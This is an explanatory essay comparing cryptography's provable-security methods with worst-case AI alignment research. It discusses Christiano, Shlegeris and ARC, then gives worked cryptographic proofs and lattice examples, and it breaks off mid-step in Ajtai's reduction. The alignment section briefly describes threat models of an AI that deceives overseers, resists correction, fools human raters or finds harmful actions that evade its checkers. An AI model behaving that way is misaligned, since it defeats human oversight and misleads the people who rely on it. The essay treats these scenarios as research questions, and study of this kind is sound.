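# Cryptography and provable security as a precedent for worst-case AI alignment research

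## The argument from cryptography and who makes it

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what their designers intend. It is hard partly because modern AI systems' behaviour comes from training on data rather than being written out by a programmer. Most alignment research is experimental. Researchers train a model, test it for faults and try to remove them. Alignment theory is a smaller line of work that uses definitions, arguments and proofs more than experiments.

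Some researchers who work on worst-case AI alignment cite cryptography as a precedent. Cryptography is the study of how to communicate and compute securely while someone tries to interfere. Modern cryptographers write down what an attacker can do and what would count as a break, design a scheme to resist that attacker, and try to prove that it does. Their schemes now protect banking, messaging and web browsing. The argument from cryptography is that a similar approach could produce ways of aligning very capable AI systems, and that researchers can start on it before those systems exist.

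Alignment theorists' work has changed a good deal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2015) chose its problems by asking what researchers would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler, for example if they had lots of computing power and only very simple goals to give the system. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now works on problems closer to real neural networks. Its researchers want a procedure that takes a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and estimates how often the network would do something catastrophic, without having to observe a catastrophe in a test. So far they can estimate the average output of one simple kind of network on random inputs, and for typical weights this takes less computation than running the network on many samples. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also has a theory agenda, and its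 *Learning Theory* is about how training shapes what a model does in settings that the training did not cover.

### Typical-case and worst-case research

Alignment researchers disagree about when to accept a method. Those who do typical-case research accept a method if it works in the situations people expect to arise, while those who do worst-case research accept it only if no plausible situation or opponent makes it fail.

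In training on human ratings, people score a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers that score well. A typical-case researcher would test the trained model on the kinds of requests users send, and would be satisfied if bad answers were rare enough. A worst-case researcher would consider the method a failure if a model could plausibly earn high scores by fooling the raters, even if nobody has yet seen a model do it.

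Paul Christiano made the best-known case for the stricter standard in 2021. Filan (2021), in a podcast interview, introduced him as an ARC researcher who had earlier run the language model alignment team at OpenAI. Christiano objected that most alignment techniques depend on detailed facts about neural networks, such as what they learn, how they generalise and how they change as they grow. He wanted training algorithms for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in "egregious misalignment", meaning an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He thought this higher bar might in some ways be easier to work towards, because thinking of one story in which an algorithm fails takes less time than finding out how it behaves in practice. Researchers can also use simple, extreme toy cases, since the algorithm has to handle those too. An algorithm that holds up across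 a very wide range of such stories has a good chance of working on future AI, whatever that looks like.

He put the chance of finding a strategy that appears to work in this sense at 25–50%, and gave roughly even odds that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only experiments would matter. At best, he expected convincing arguments and some years of people trying and failing to find a plausible way the strategy could go wrong, rather than a literal proof of safety. ARC's report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, on how to get a model to report honestly what it knows, also aims at a solution for the worst case.

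### Three meanings of "worst case"

People who compare the two fields use "worst case" for at least three things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

In the theory of algorithms, "worst case" means the hardest instance of a problem. An algorithm's worst-case running time at size n is the largest number of steps it takes on any input of that size. This can be a poor guide to practice. The simplex algorithm, a standard way of finding the best plan under a set of linear constraints, is fast on almost all the inputs people give it, but on certain inputs the number of steps grows exponentially. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained the mismatch by showing that adding a little random noise makes even those inputs easy on average.

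Cryptographers usually use "worst case" to mean the *strongest adversary*. They fix what an attacker can see, do and compute, and ask for a scheme that no attacker within those limits can break. This requirement covers every allowed attacker but not every key, because the honest user picks the key at random. So a scheme can have a few weak keys and still be secure, as long as a random choice almost never picks one. For the same reason, a problem with only a few hard instances is useless for making keys.

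Christiano's standard concerns the *least favourable facts*, meaning the worst way the truth about AI could plausibly turn out. No opponent needs to choose those facts, since networks might just happen to learn something that makes a given training method go wrong. The weak point is the word "plausible". Christiano had no exact definition of it, and he counted this imprecision as a major reason for doubting that theory would solve alignment as it has solved other problems.

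Worst-case alignment researchers mostly work with the least favourable facts, but they also need the strongest adversary, because a capable AI might itself work against its overseers. Yudkowsky's *AI safety mindset* compares AI safety with computer security because a security defender faces intelligent people who hunt for any flaw, while an AI designer faces a system that may be smarter than the designer and may find unforeseen ways to get what it is optimising for. Hardest instances also matter, because cryptographers generally believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code is little more useful than running it. If a neural network were scrambled this way, ARC's kind of analysis would be hopeless on the finished weights, which is one reason its researchers plan to watch the training process as well.

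Mixing up these meanings leads to bad arguments. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris (2021) gave an example from his own thinking, a mistake he noticed just before writing the post. Suppose ten clever people check the actions that a misaligned AI proposes. The AI will search for a harmful action that all ten miss, and it needs only one, so blocking most such actions achieves little. The algorithm that adjusts a network's weights during training, by contrast, does not search for harmful networks. If a few of the networks it could produce would pass every check and then do harm, the risk depends on how common they are, not just on whether they exist. A cryptographer's habits suit the checkers' problem better than the question of what training is likely to produce.

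### Cryptography as the precedent

Christiano brought up cryptography when he asked himself whether a research method like his had ever worked well. He first noted that theorists of algorithms use "worst case" to mean something like a particular graph on which an algorithm runs slowly, while his own worst cases were stories about the world, which nobody can ever specify completely. He then argued that some areas of computer science had started out similarly vague. At the beginning of modern cryptography, he wrote, one could describe the method as "Tell a story about how someone learns something about your secret". This gradually became exact definitions such as semantic security, which says roughly that seeing an encrypted message gives an eavesdropper no useful help in learning anything about its contents. Cryptographers still go back to the informal process when they need a new definition.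 His other example was zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. The people who developed them worked with intuitive ideas of "cheating" and "learning" before they could define either.

Christiano used cryptography to show that a field can begin with stories and end with definitions. People often take a broader claim from the comparison, but he did not say that alignment would end up with cryptography's guarantees. He granted that most of theoretical computer science gets through the story stage quickly. He attributed some of that speed to the field's taste, and added that very few people had yet tried his approach to alignment, so its progress might not be slow for the number of people working on it. When a reader asked which part of theoretical computer science would help alignment most, he named learning theory, the mathematics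 of what an algorithm can learn from data. He also mentioned cryptography, as good practice at turning fuzzy problems into formal ones. Another reader took the opposite lesson from the same history and asked why the analogy had not made Christiano much more pessimistic.

Shlegeris used cryptography to make a different point, about why a researcher might assume the worst without believing it. His example is public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate privately even if they have never shared a secret. One of them publishes a key that anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps the key that unlocks it secret. Its inventors assumed an eavesdropper who reads every message. Shlegeris imagined someone objecting that this is absurdly pessimistic, since most of the time nobody is listening. The cryptographer can agree and still make the assumption, because it is simple and convenient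 for solving the problem. Either it leads to a method that also works in every milder situation, or the cryptographer learns that users will need some other way to keep eavesdroppers out.

Alignment researchers also make assumptions of this kind. Some look for alignment methods that would remain competitive without any useful global coordination on AI, although they expect some coordination. Others assume that they cannot inspect a model's internal workings, because they want a training method that does not depend on inspection. A reason to think that such an assumption makes the problem impossible would count against it, but the assumption can be unrealistic, since nobody offered it as a forecast.

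Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher who wrote his doctoral thesis on worst-case assumptions, offered a reason of that sort in the comments on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*. Another commenter had praised worst-case assumptions as often far easier to reason about than realistic ones. Steinhardt answered that in machine learning they usually make a problem unsolvable. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem (roughly, that no learning algorithm beats any other when averaged over all possible problems), which means that any success has to rest on some assumption about the data. A researcher can still treat one feature as worst-case, but then has to choose which one. Steinhardt was more hopeful that assumptions taken from experiments would keep holding as AI advanced. A reply in the same thread pointed out that the goal matters, because accurate prediction is impossible in the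 worst case but doing nearly as well as the best available strategy can be achievable. It is an open question whether "never deliberately harm people" is more like the achievable goal.

### The exchange under Pragmatic AI Safety

A short discussion on an online forum contains most of the disagreement. Pragmatic AI Safety, a series of posts, favors steady, measurable improvement over the search for complete solutions. One post in the series points out that the military and information security specialists, who deal with intelligent enemies all the time, try to make attacks more expensive rather than make failure impossible. It adds that even RSA, a widely used public-key scheme, is not provably unbreakable. Anyone who could factor large numbers efficiently could break it.

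A commenter replied that cryptography nonetheless has a good record of producing innovations by aiming for rigorous guarantees under certain assumptions, and that those innovations have been extremely valuable for computer security. Was the original claim overstated, or was it only that the field should also rely on other approaches?

One author agreed that cryptography lends itself to proof, but with three qualifications. RSA depends on the belief that factoring is hard, which people hold because many have tried to do it efficiently and failed. Encryption is also only part of security, and a proof about an algorithm does not ensure that users' private keys stay secret. Finally, the author said that theory is more limited for deep learning than for cryptography.

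The remark about RSA is true, but it weakens the commenter's argument less than it seems to, because the commenter had already said "under certain assumptions". It does clarify what kind of guarantee cryptography offers. Cryptographers who lack proofs hope that the functions that have survived attack are secure, as Quanta Magazine (2022) reported. Specialists agree with the author about the place of encryption within security. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) calls cryptography essential for activity on the internet but unable to secure it alone, because surrounding systems have flaws and people bypass inconvenient protections. The claim about deep learning matters most for alignment, but the exchange covered it with only one sentence and a reference to an earlier post.

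The commenter accepted the points about encryption and deep learning but was still unsure how much computer security would have lost without its theorists. The reasoning in *Eliciting latent knowledge* seemed to the commenter quite similar to that of cryptography, which at least had a track record.

### The argument in four premises

Nobody in these discussions writes the whole argument out. Put together from its parts, it goes like this:

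1. The method worked in cryptography. Researchers who began with adversarial definitions and proofs produced tools that people can depend on.
2. It worked because it was adversarial and put theory first, and not mainly for some other reason.
3. Alignment is similar enough to cryptography, in the respects that made the method work, for it to work again.
4. There is enough time for it to work before the AI systems in question arrive.

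If all four hold, worst-case alignment theory is a reasonable but uncertain bet. If any of them fails, the precedent does little to support the research, though there may be other reasons to do it.

Premise 1 is the least controversial, as long as "depend on" allows for unproved assumptions and for the parts of security that encryption does not cover. Premise 2 is harder to assess than it looks, because cryptographers may owe part of their success to their subject rather than their method. Schneier (2026), in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, noted that the mathematics of encryption greatly favours the defender, because adding one bit to a key doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the user. The rest of computer security is a fast arms race with no such advantage. Still, someone had to find functions that give the defender this advantage and work out what a secure use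 of them would be. Questions like this rarely have a clear answer. The forum post *Is theory good or bad for AI safety?* illustrates the difficulty with the question of which parts of a mobile phone would not exist without the theory of relativity.

On premise 3, some researchers think the similarity is already visible. *A perspective on AI safety* draws from cryptography the lesson that even sophisticated defences are hard to trust without a clear account of why they should hold, and proposes basing explicit guarantees for AI on regularities that experiments have found to be stable. Wei Dai, who has worked in cryptography, is much more doubtful. In comments on *Provably safe AI worldview and projects*, Dai feared that somebody would prove an AI design safe and that the proof, or the definition of safety behind it, would turn out to be wrong. Dai said that both kinds of mistake still happen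 often in cryptography after decades of practice, and that a proof about an advanced AI would probably be far more error-prone. Dai added that this experience of cryptography was more than ten years old.

Dai's objection also applies to premise 4, because cryptographers needed decades to define concepts that seem much simpler than safety. The plan discussed in that thread relies on powerful AI theorem provers, which could make proving much faster. They would be less help with a bad definition, because a prover checks whether a conclusion follows from the definitions it is given, not whether those definitions capture what people care about. Christiano wanted theoretical and applied work to go on in parallel rather than waiting for the theory, and he expected the applied work to end up orders of magnitude larger even if someone found a really good algorithm on paper.

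## How a security proof works

Security proofs in cryptography are conditional. A typical one shows that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve a mathematical problem believed to be infeasible. In *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*, Bellare (1999) sometimes preferred the name "reductionist security" to "provable security", because nobody proves a scheme secure outright and the central step is probably writing the definition, which involves no proving.

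The work goes in this order:

1. Define a security game. Its rules fix what the adversary can see and do, and exactly what counts as a win.
2. Build a scheme, usually from simpler components.
3. State the hardness assumption, meaning the problem that supposedly no feasible algorithm can solve.
4. Give a reduction, a procedure that turns any adversary who wins the game into an algorithm that solves the hard problem.

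Bellare described the reduction as a wrapper. If someone has a program that breaks the scheme, the cryptographer can wrap some simple code around it to get a program that provably breaks RSA. So if RSA is unbreakable, the original program cannot exist.

Designers need a proof like this because good components do not guarantee a good scheme. A block cipher scrambles a block of fixed size using a secret key. If a designer encrypts a long file in the obvious way, by scrambling each block separately, identical blocks come out identical and an eavesdropper can see where the file repeats itself, even if the cipher itself is excellent.

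### Ciphers judged by known attacks

For a long time, the best evidence for a cipher's security was that nobody had broken it. Hwang, Kim and Lee describe classical cipher design as a loop in which someone finds an attack and the designer revises the scheme, without ever knowing whether it is finally right.

Rogaway (2016), in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*, recalled a late example, Kerberos, a system from MIT that lets computers on a network confirm who they are talking to. One account of its design took the form of a play in which Athena, a system developer, proposes a protocol, Euripides attacks it, and Athena goes back to work. After several rounds Euripides has no more complaints, and Kerberos is finished. Rogaway and Bellare read every paper on such protocols that they could find, and none came close to defining the goal.

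Failed attacks on a scheme do not show that it resists attacks nobody has tried, and without a definition of a break, there is no claim to prove. Reductions still depend on people having tried and failed to solve a problem, but they rely on a few mathematical problems that many people study, so researchers do not have to start a new record of failed attacks for each scheme.

### Rabin's scheme and semantic security

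*Digitalized Signatures and Public-Key Functions as Intractable as Factorization* (Rabin, 1979) seems to contain the first result of this kind. RSA, then about a year old, uses a public number n that is the product of two large secret primes, and there might be an easier way to break it than factoring n. Rabin proposed a similar function that, in its simplest form, squares a number and keeps the remainder after division by n. Someone who knows the two primes can undo this by taking square roots. Rabin proved that anyone who could undo it without knowing the primes could also factor n, so breaking this function is at least as hard as factoring.

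In the proof, we square a random number k modulo n and give the result to the supposed root-finder. The result has four square roots modulo n, and nothing in it indicates which one was k, so half the time the root-finder returns a root other than k and n − k. The difference between that root and k then shares exactly one prime factor with n. For example, if n = 77 and k = 10, the square is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. The square roots of 23 modulo 77 are 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the root-finder returns 45, the difference is 35, and the greatest common divisor of 35 and 77 is 7.

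Even a root-finder that worked for one square in a thousand would be enough to factor n, after about 2,000 tries on average. So if n is infeasible to factor, forging even a small percentage of signatures is infeasible too. (A digital signature lets anyone check that a message came from the owner of a key.) The result covers almost all messages for a given n, but it doesn't show that every n is hard to factor. The user still has to pick primes at random and trust that their product is hard to factor. Lattice cryptographers can partly close this gap for their own problems.

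Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, found two weaknesses in using such functions for encryption. First, Rabin's argument needs a root-finder that works on random numbers, but people send things like English sentences. A program that decoded only sentences would break the scheme but be useless for factoring, because a random k would almost never be a sentence, and anyone who started from a sentence would get the same sentence back. Second, a function can be hard to undo completely and still leak part of its input. In a card game over the telephone, leaking a card's suit is enough to spoil the game. And if a public-key scheme always encrypts the same message in the same way, an eavesdropper who expects "yes" or "no" can encrypt both and compare the results with the message sent.

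Their answer was semantic security, which requires that whatever someone can efficiently compute about a message from its encryption, they could also have computed without it. This is a natural requirement but awkward to prove, because it covers every possible fact about the message. So they also defined a game where an adversary chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one, and tries to guess which it is. They proved that any scheme that withstands this game is semantically secure. *GM-Security and Semantic Security Revisited* (Dodis and Ruhl, 1999) later gave a much simpler proof that the two definitions are equivalent. One direction is easy to see, because if encryption leaked some fact, an adversary could choose two messages that differ in that fact and use the leak to tell which was encrypted. An MIT thesis, *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems* (1986),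 showed that a third definition, by Andrew Yao, was essentially equivalent too. When people start from different intuitions and arrive at the same notion, that is some evidence that the notion is good.

Goldwasser and Micali also built a scheme that met their definition, assuming that a problem in number theory is hard. It uses fresh random numbers each time, so every message has many possible encryptions. The encryptions were much longer than the messages, because each bit of a message became a number as long as n.

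### One proof from start to finish

A simpler scheme, for two people who already share a secret key, shows all four steps. It uses a *pseudorandom generator*, a function G that stretches a short random key k into a long string that looks random.

In the game, the adversary, A, submits two messages of the same length, m₀ and m₁. A referee picks a random key, tosses a coin to set b to 0 or 1, encrypts m_b, and gives A the result. A then guesses b. Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so A's advantage is how far its success probability is from one half.

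To encrypt a message m, the sender computes G(k) and flips the bits of m where G(k) has a 1. Cryptographers write this as c = G(k) ⊕ m. The receiver flips the same bits back.

**The assumption.** A *distinguisher*, D, takes a string w and outputs 1 for "from the generator" or 0 for "truly random". Its advantage is the probability that it outputs 1 on a string from the generator, minus the probability that it outputs 1 on a truly random string. The proof assumes that no feasible distinguisher has more than a tiny advantage.

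**The reduction.** Suppose A guesses correctly with probability ½ + ε. Then D can use A as follows:

1. D receives w, starts A, and collects m₀ and m₁.
2. D tosses a coin to choose b and gives A the string w ⊕ m_b.
3. D outputs 1 if A guesses b correctly, and 0 otherwise.

If w came from the generator, A is playing the game in which it guesses correctly with probability ½ + ε, so D outputs 1 with that probability.

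If w is truly random, the string A receives gives it no information about which message D chose. Suppose that m₀ is 0000, m₁ is 1111, and A receives 1101. Then either D chose m₀ and w was 1101, or D chose m₁ and w was 0010. Those two values of w were equally likely, so the two messages are too. A therefore guesses correctly with probability exactly ½, whatever its strategy and however long it computes.

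D's advantage is therefore (½ + ε) − ½ = ε, the same as A's. An adversary who was right 51% of the time would give a distinguisher that outputs 1 on 51% of the generator's strings and 50% of random ones. D also takes hardly any longer than A. So if no distinguisher with a given running time has an advantage above 2^-80, then no adversary with about the same running time can beat blind guessing by more than 2^-80. (Conventions vary here. If D's advantage also meant the distance from one half, in a game where a coin decides which kind of string D gets, it would be ε/2.)

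D runs A without using any knowledge of how A works, so the proof covers attacks nobody has thought of. For this to work, D must be able to imitate everything A would receive in the real game, and a simple program must be able to check whether A won.

The assumption itself remains unproved. The lecture notes *PRGs and security* (2023) explain that secure generators can exist only if P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. For a generator G, the solution is the key k, because anyone who has k can check that a string is G(k). If P equalled NP, it would also be easy to find out whether such a key exists, and so to distinguish any generator's output from random strings. An unconditional proof that some generator is secure would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP.

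### Tightness

The reduction above loses nothing, but many others lose a great deal. Cryptographers call a reduction *tight* if it loses little. The standard example is a way of signing messages with RSA. The signer first applies a hash function, which turns a message of any length into a number with no visible pattern, and then uses the secret key to invert the RSA function on that number. Anyone can check the signature by applying the public RSA function to it and comparing the result with the message's hash. In *full-domain hash*, the hash values are spread over the whole range of numbers RSA works on. The standards of the mid-1990s instead used a sparse and highly patterned set of values, and nobody could derive the standards' security from the assumption that RSA is hard to invert.

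Bellare and Rogaway (1996), in *The Exact Security of Digital Signatures*, worked out how much security the original proof for full-domain hash loses. The proof turns a forger into a program that inverts RSA on a random target number y. This program runs the forger and answers all its requests for hashes and signatures. For most messages, it picks a random number r, applies the public RSA function to r, and reports the result as the message's hash. It can then sign that message if asked, because r is the signature. For one message, which it picks at random in advance, it reports y as the hash. If the forger forges a signature on that message, the signature is the inverse of y. If the forger makes q requests in all, the program has picked the right message with probability 1/q. So the forger's chance of success could be as much as q times the chance of inverting RSA.

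An attacker can compute hashes privately and very fast, so q might be as large as 2^60. If nobody with a realistic budget can invert RSA with probability above 2^-128, the proof guarantees only that forgery has a probability of at most 2^60 × 2^-128 = 2^-68, so a 128-bit assumption gives a guarantee of about 68 bits. Bellare and Rogaway's own example started from 2^-61, which left a bound of one half, practically no guarantee.

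Users can make up for the loss with longer keys, but those make RSA slower. By the 1996 estimates, full-domain hash needed a modulus (the public number n) of 3,447 bits to get the guarantee that a tight proof would give with 1,024. Bellare and Rogaway therefore designed PSS, which mixes a fresh random string into every signature. The inverting program can then hide the target in every hash the forger asks for and still produce signatures, using random strings the forger has not asked about. It no longer has to guess, and the remaining loss is a small added term that shrinks exponentially as the random strings and hashes get longer.

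Coron's *On the Exact Security of Full Domain Hash* (2000) improved the proof without changing the scheme. Its inverting program hides the target in a fraction of the hashes instead of just one. The program fails if the forger asks for a signature on a message with one of those hashes, but with the right fraction the loss is only about 2.7 times the number of *signatures* the forger sees. This matters because a signer can refuse to sign more than, say, 2^30 messages, while nobody can limit how many hashes an attacker computes. With a limit of 2^30 signatures, the guarantee in the example rises from 68 bits to about 97.

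Full-domain hash itself did not change between the two proofs. The 68 bits were the most anyone could prove at the time, not evidence of an attack that would take that little work. Still, a user who ignores the gap may have less protection than the proof suggests. In *Another Look at Tightness*, Chatterjee, Menezes and Sarkar (2011) studied message authentication codes, short tags that show a message came from someone who holds a shared key. They found that security fell below the desirable level when there were many users and designers had chosen key sizes without allowing for the loss in the proof. They also questioned the practical value of loose proofs in general. In the follow-up, *Another look at tightness II*, Chatterjee, Koblitz and colleagues (2017) complained that leading researchers often fail to take the problem seriously enough, even for protocols of practical importance.

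### The random oracle model

In the proof for full-domain hash, the inverting program makes up the hash values itself, so it can insert the target among them. A real forger would compute the hash values with a published hash function, and the program would have no opportunity to do this.

The proof gets around this by treating the hash function as a *random oracle*, an imaginary public device that gives a random answer to each new question and the same answer if the question is repeated. Bellare and Rogaway (1993), in *Random Oracles are Practical*, turned this idea into a general method. The designer defines the problem in a world where everyone, including the adversary, can consult the oracle, then devises a protocol and proves it secure in that world. Finally, the designer replaces the oracle with an actual hash function. A real hash function has a short description, so it cannot be random,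 and Bellare and Rogaway acknowledged that this last step is a heuristic, which people trust because it has worked so far.

Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi showed in 1998 that some schemes are secure with a random oracle but insecure with any actual function in its place. Bellare called their examples somewhat contrived and noted that no real construction in the literature had failed this way. The case for the model was that cryptanalysts who attack these constructions usually treat the hash function as random anyway. A random-oracle proof rules out all attacks of that type, unless the underlying mathematical problem is easy. That seems a fair defence, but the guarantee is weaker than the one in the worked proof, which needs no random oracle.

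### Making proofs useful to engineers

The random oracle model was part of a larger effort by Bellare and Rogaway, who had studied at MIT before working at IBM. In the 1980s, theorists usually stated their results in terms of what happens as keys grow longer. They called a scheme secure if no attacker whose running time grew only polynomially with the key length had more than a "negligible" chance of success. This made it easier to develop a deep theory, but an engineer with a 128-bit cipher could not use these results to calculate how secure it was. The schemes were also slow. Bellare judged that provable security had, until then, had disappointingly little effect on practice.

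Rogaway recalled that he had expected to bring the science of cryptography to practitioners who lacked it, but found that they were in many ways ahead, working on problems theorists had never heard of. IBM's cryptographers dealt with the gap by sometimes writing theory papers and sometimes designing real systems by intuition. Bellare and Rogaway wanted to do both at once, so they proved things about the components engineers already used, above all block ciphers.

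Proving a fixed cipher secure looked impossible at first. Some quick program always breaks it, if only because the program could have the answer built in, so security can't mean that no efficient attacker exists. Instead of sorting ciphers into secure and insecure, Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway gave each attacker a number, called its advantage, and proved inequalities between these numbers. With Joe Kilian, they applied this method to CBC-MAC, a widely standardised way of making authentication codes from a block cipher. If an attacker sees codes for a billion one-kilobyte messages, made with the standard cipher AES, the chance of a forgery is at most 2^-55 more than the insecurity of AES itself. Other researchers had an attack on CBC-MAC that needs roughly as many messages as it takes for the proof's guarantee to run out, so the guarantee could not be extended to many more messages.

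The programme also influenced a major standard. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher published an attack on the RSA encryption format that web browsers used. The company behind the format switched to OAEP, a design by Bellare and Rogaway, because of its proof of security. As Bellare pointed out, Bleichenbacher's attack fails against OAEP even though its designers had not thought of such an attack. (The proof itself later turned out to have a gap, which other cryptographers repaired for RSA.)

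This history suggests that cryptography's success depended on engineering as well as theory. Theorists supplied the definitions and the reductions, but engineers had already found many of the problems worth defining. The proofs had little effect on practice until people who knew both theory and engineering reworked them.

### What a proof asserts

The theorem about the generator-based scheme covers only an adversary with limited computing time who sees one message encrypted under a fresh random key. If the sender uses the same key twice, the theorem no longer applies and the scheme fails badly, because combining the two encrypted messages cancels out the generator's string and leaves the two original messages combined with each other. The theorem also doesn't cover tampering. Flipping a bit of the encrypted message flips the same bit of the decrypted message, so an attacker who knows where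 the amount appears in a payment order can change it without being able to read it.

The usual games do not model some attacks, such as measuring how long a computer takes to decrypt or how much power it uses. Bellare pointed out that such attacks break some schemes with proofs but not others, because the proofs do not cover them. The proofs do not cover software bugs either.

If the hardness assumption fails, the proof no longer gives any assurance, although the scheme may still be secure. Weaker assumptions are therefore better, but cryptographers often cannot tell which of two assumptions is weaker. Bellare compared OAEP, which needs a random oracle, with a scheme by Cramer and Shoup, which needs no random oracle but relies on a newer and less studied problem, and concluded that there was no way to rank their guarantees. A third scheme, by Dolev, Dwork and Naor, clearly assumed less than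 OAEP but was many orders of magnitude less efficient than any practical scheme. Bellare advised non-specialists judging a claim of provable security to check that there is a formal definition, and then at least to look for a description of the algorithm that turns an attacker on the scheme into a solver of the hard problem.

A proof can also be correct but rely on a definition of security that doesn't match what users need. *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1997) gave exact definitions of security for encryption with a shared key. The definitions covered only privacy, and Rogaway recalled that it had not occurred to the researchers that there was any alternative. But people who used encryption often assumed that it would also reveal tampering, as the designers of Kerberos had. The definitions also required good random numbers for every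 message, which programmers routinely failed to supply. Between 2000 and 2006, Rogaway and colleagues developed a new definition that covers both privacy and tampering and requires only a value that never repeats, such as a counter. TLS 1.3, a version of the protocol that secures web connections, allows only this newer kind of encryption.

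## Lattice cryptography and the link from worst-case to average-case hardness

Rabin's proof is no help if the user's n happens to be easy to factor. Lattice cryptographers can do better. For some of their problems, anyone who could solve random instances, even a small fraction of them, could also solve every instance of a related lattice problem, including the hardest. This is "worst case" in the algorithm theorist's sense, and it is the best-known example of cryptographers getting security out of it. The same theory lies behind the main post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to resist attackers with quantum computers. (A large enough quantum computer could factor RSA's n quickly.)

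### Why one hard instance is not enough

Users generate keys at random, so their security depends on how hard a random instance of the problem is. A random instance can be much easier than the hardest one. For example, nobody knows a fast algorithm for factoring the product of two large primes on an ordinary computer, but half of all whole numbers are even, so 2 is a factor. A program that made keys by picking from all the whole numbers of a certain length would produce very weak keys, even though the worst case of factoring would be just as hard.

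Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman's 1978 knapsack scheme had a subtler version of this. It relied on the problem of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total. That problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. But the owner of a key has to be able to decrypt, so Merkle and Hellman took easy lists and disguised them as hard ones. Adi Shamir found a fast way to undo the disguise. His attack worked even though the general problem is NP-hard, because the key generator never produced the hard instances.

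A designer needs a way to draw instances at random, together with their secrets, so that nearly all of them are hard. A single instance, even the hardest, would not be enough, because each user needs a different key and must know the secret that goes with it.

### The lattice problems

Take n independent vectors b₁, …, bₙ. The lattice they generate is the set of all their whole-number combinations:

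L = { z₁b₁ + … + zₙbₙ : z₁, …, zₙ are whole numbers }

The generating vectors are called a *basis*, and a lattice has many bases. For example, the vectors (5, 8) and (8, 13) generate every point in the plane with whole-number coordinates. This lattice contains the very short vector (1, 0), but that is not obvious from the basis, because (1, 0) = 13·(5, 8) − 8·(8, 13).

In the *shortest-vector problem* (SVP), we get a basis and have to find a nonzero lattice vector of the least possible length, λ₁(L). In the approximate version, with factor γ, any nonzero v in L will do if

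‖v‖ ≤ γ · λ₁(L).

This is easy in two dimensions, but in hundreds of dimensions the standard algorithms for the exact problem take time exponential in n. LLL, a fast algorithm from 1982, finds a fairly short vector but guarantees only a factor γ that is exponential in n. Cryptographers mostly care about factors in between, such as n or n².

The theorems use two variants. GapSVP is the problem of deciding whether a lattice's shortest vector has length at most 1 or more than γ, given that one of these is true. SIVP is the problem of finding n linearly independent lattice vectors, the longest of which is within a factor γ of the shortest possible.

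None of this involves random choices yet. The *short integer solution* problem (SIS) does. Fill a matrix A, with n rows and m columns, with random numbers from 0 to q − 1. The task is to find a nonzero vector z of whole numbers with

A z ≡ 0 (mod q) and ‖z‖ ≤ β.

With n = 1, q = 17 and A = (5, 8, 3), one answer is z = (1, −1, 1), because 5 − 8 + 3 = 0. The limit β makes the problem hard, since without it (17, 0, 0) would also count. SIS leads directly to a hash function that takes a string z of m zeros and ones and outputs A z mod q. Anyone who finds two different strings with the same output can subtract one from the other to get a solution to SIS whose entries are all −1, 0 or 1.

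For encryption, cryptographers mostly use *learning with errors* (LWE). Someone picks a secret vector s of n numbers modulo q, and publishes random vectors aᵢ together with

bᵢ = ⟨aᵢ, s⟩ + eᵢ (mod q),

where ⟨aᵢ, s⟩ means multiplying matching entries and adding up, and the errors eᵢ are small random numbers. The task is to find s.

### A small LWE example

Let q = 17 and let the secret be s = (4, 7). Without errors, two equations are enough:

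2s₁ + 3s₂ ≡ 12
5s₁ + s₂ ≡ 10

The lower equation gives s₂ ≡ 10 − 5s₁. Substituting this into the upper equation gives 13s₁ ≡ 1. Since 13 × 4 = 52, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 17, s₁ is 4. Then s₂ ≡ 10 − 20 ≡ 7. This is school algebra with remainders, and it stays fast with thousands of unknowns.

Now add errors of −1, 0 or 1 to the right-hand sides, and include a third equation:

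2s₁ + 3s₂ ≈ 13
5s₁ + s₂ ≈ 9
3s₁ + 11s₂ ≈ 3

The same algebra on the top two lines gives s = (5, 1). This solution satisfies both equations exactly, but its second coordinate is far from 7. Elimination multiplies equations before combining them, which also multiplies their errors. With more unknowns, the errors soon spread over the whole range from 0 to 16, and the answer is useless.

The bottom equation rules out (5, 1), which gives 15 + 11 = 26 ≡ 9, because no error of size 1 turns 9 into 3. We can still find the secret by guessing the errors. The top two equations have three possible errors each, so there are nine combinations, each giving a candidate for s. Only (4, 7) satisfies the bottom equation to within 1. This method works for two unknowns, but with 512 there would be 3^512 combinations, or about 2^811. Much better attacks exist, but all the known ones are infeasible at the sizes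 people use.

In Oded Regev's encryption scheme, the noisy equations are the public key. To send a bit, the sender adds up a random selection of them and, if the bit is 1, also adds about q/2 to the right-hand side. The owner of s calculates what the right-hand side would be without errors and subtracts it from the one received. The difference is near 0 if the bit is 0 and near q/2 if the bit is 1, as long as the total error is small enough. The security proof assumes that nobody can tell LWE equations from equations with completely random right-hand sides, which resembles the assumption about pseudorandom generators.

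### Ajtai's reduction

Miklós Ajtai found the link between random and worst-case instances in *Generating Hard Instances of Lattice Problems* (1996). His reduction turns a program that solves SIS for a noticeable fraction of random matrices into one that finds short vectors in *any* lattice of dimension n. The steps below follow a later, simpler version by Daniele Micciancio and Regev.

1. Start with an arbitrary lattice L and a basis whose vectors may be very long.
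2. Pick a random short vector y from a bell curve. The curve has to be just wide enough that, if someone centred a copy of it on every lattice point, the copies would blur into an even grey. It follows that the position of y relative to the lattice is uniformly random.
3. The basis vectors are the edges of a slanted box, and copies of the box fill all of space. Cut it into q slices in each direction, which makes qⁿ cells. Shift y into the box by a lattice vector and note which cell it lands in, as a column a of n numbers from 0 to q − 1.
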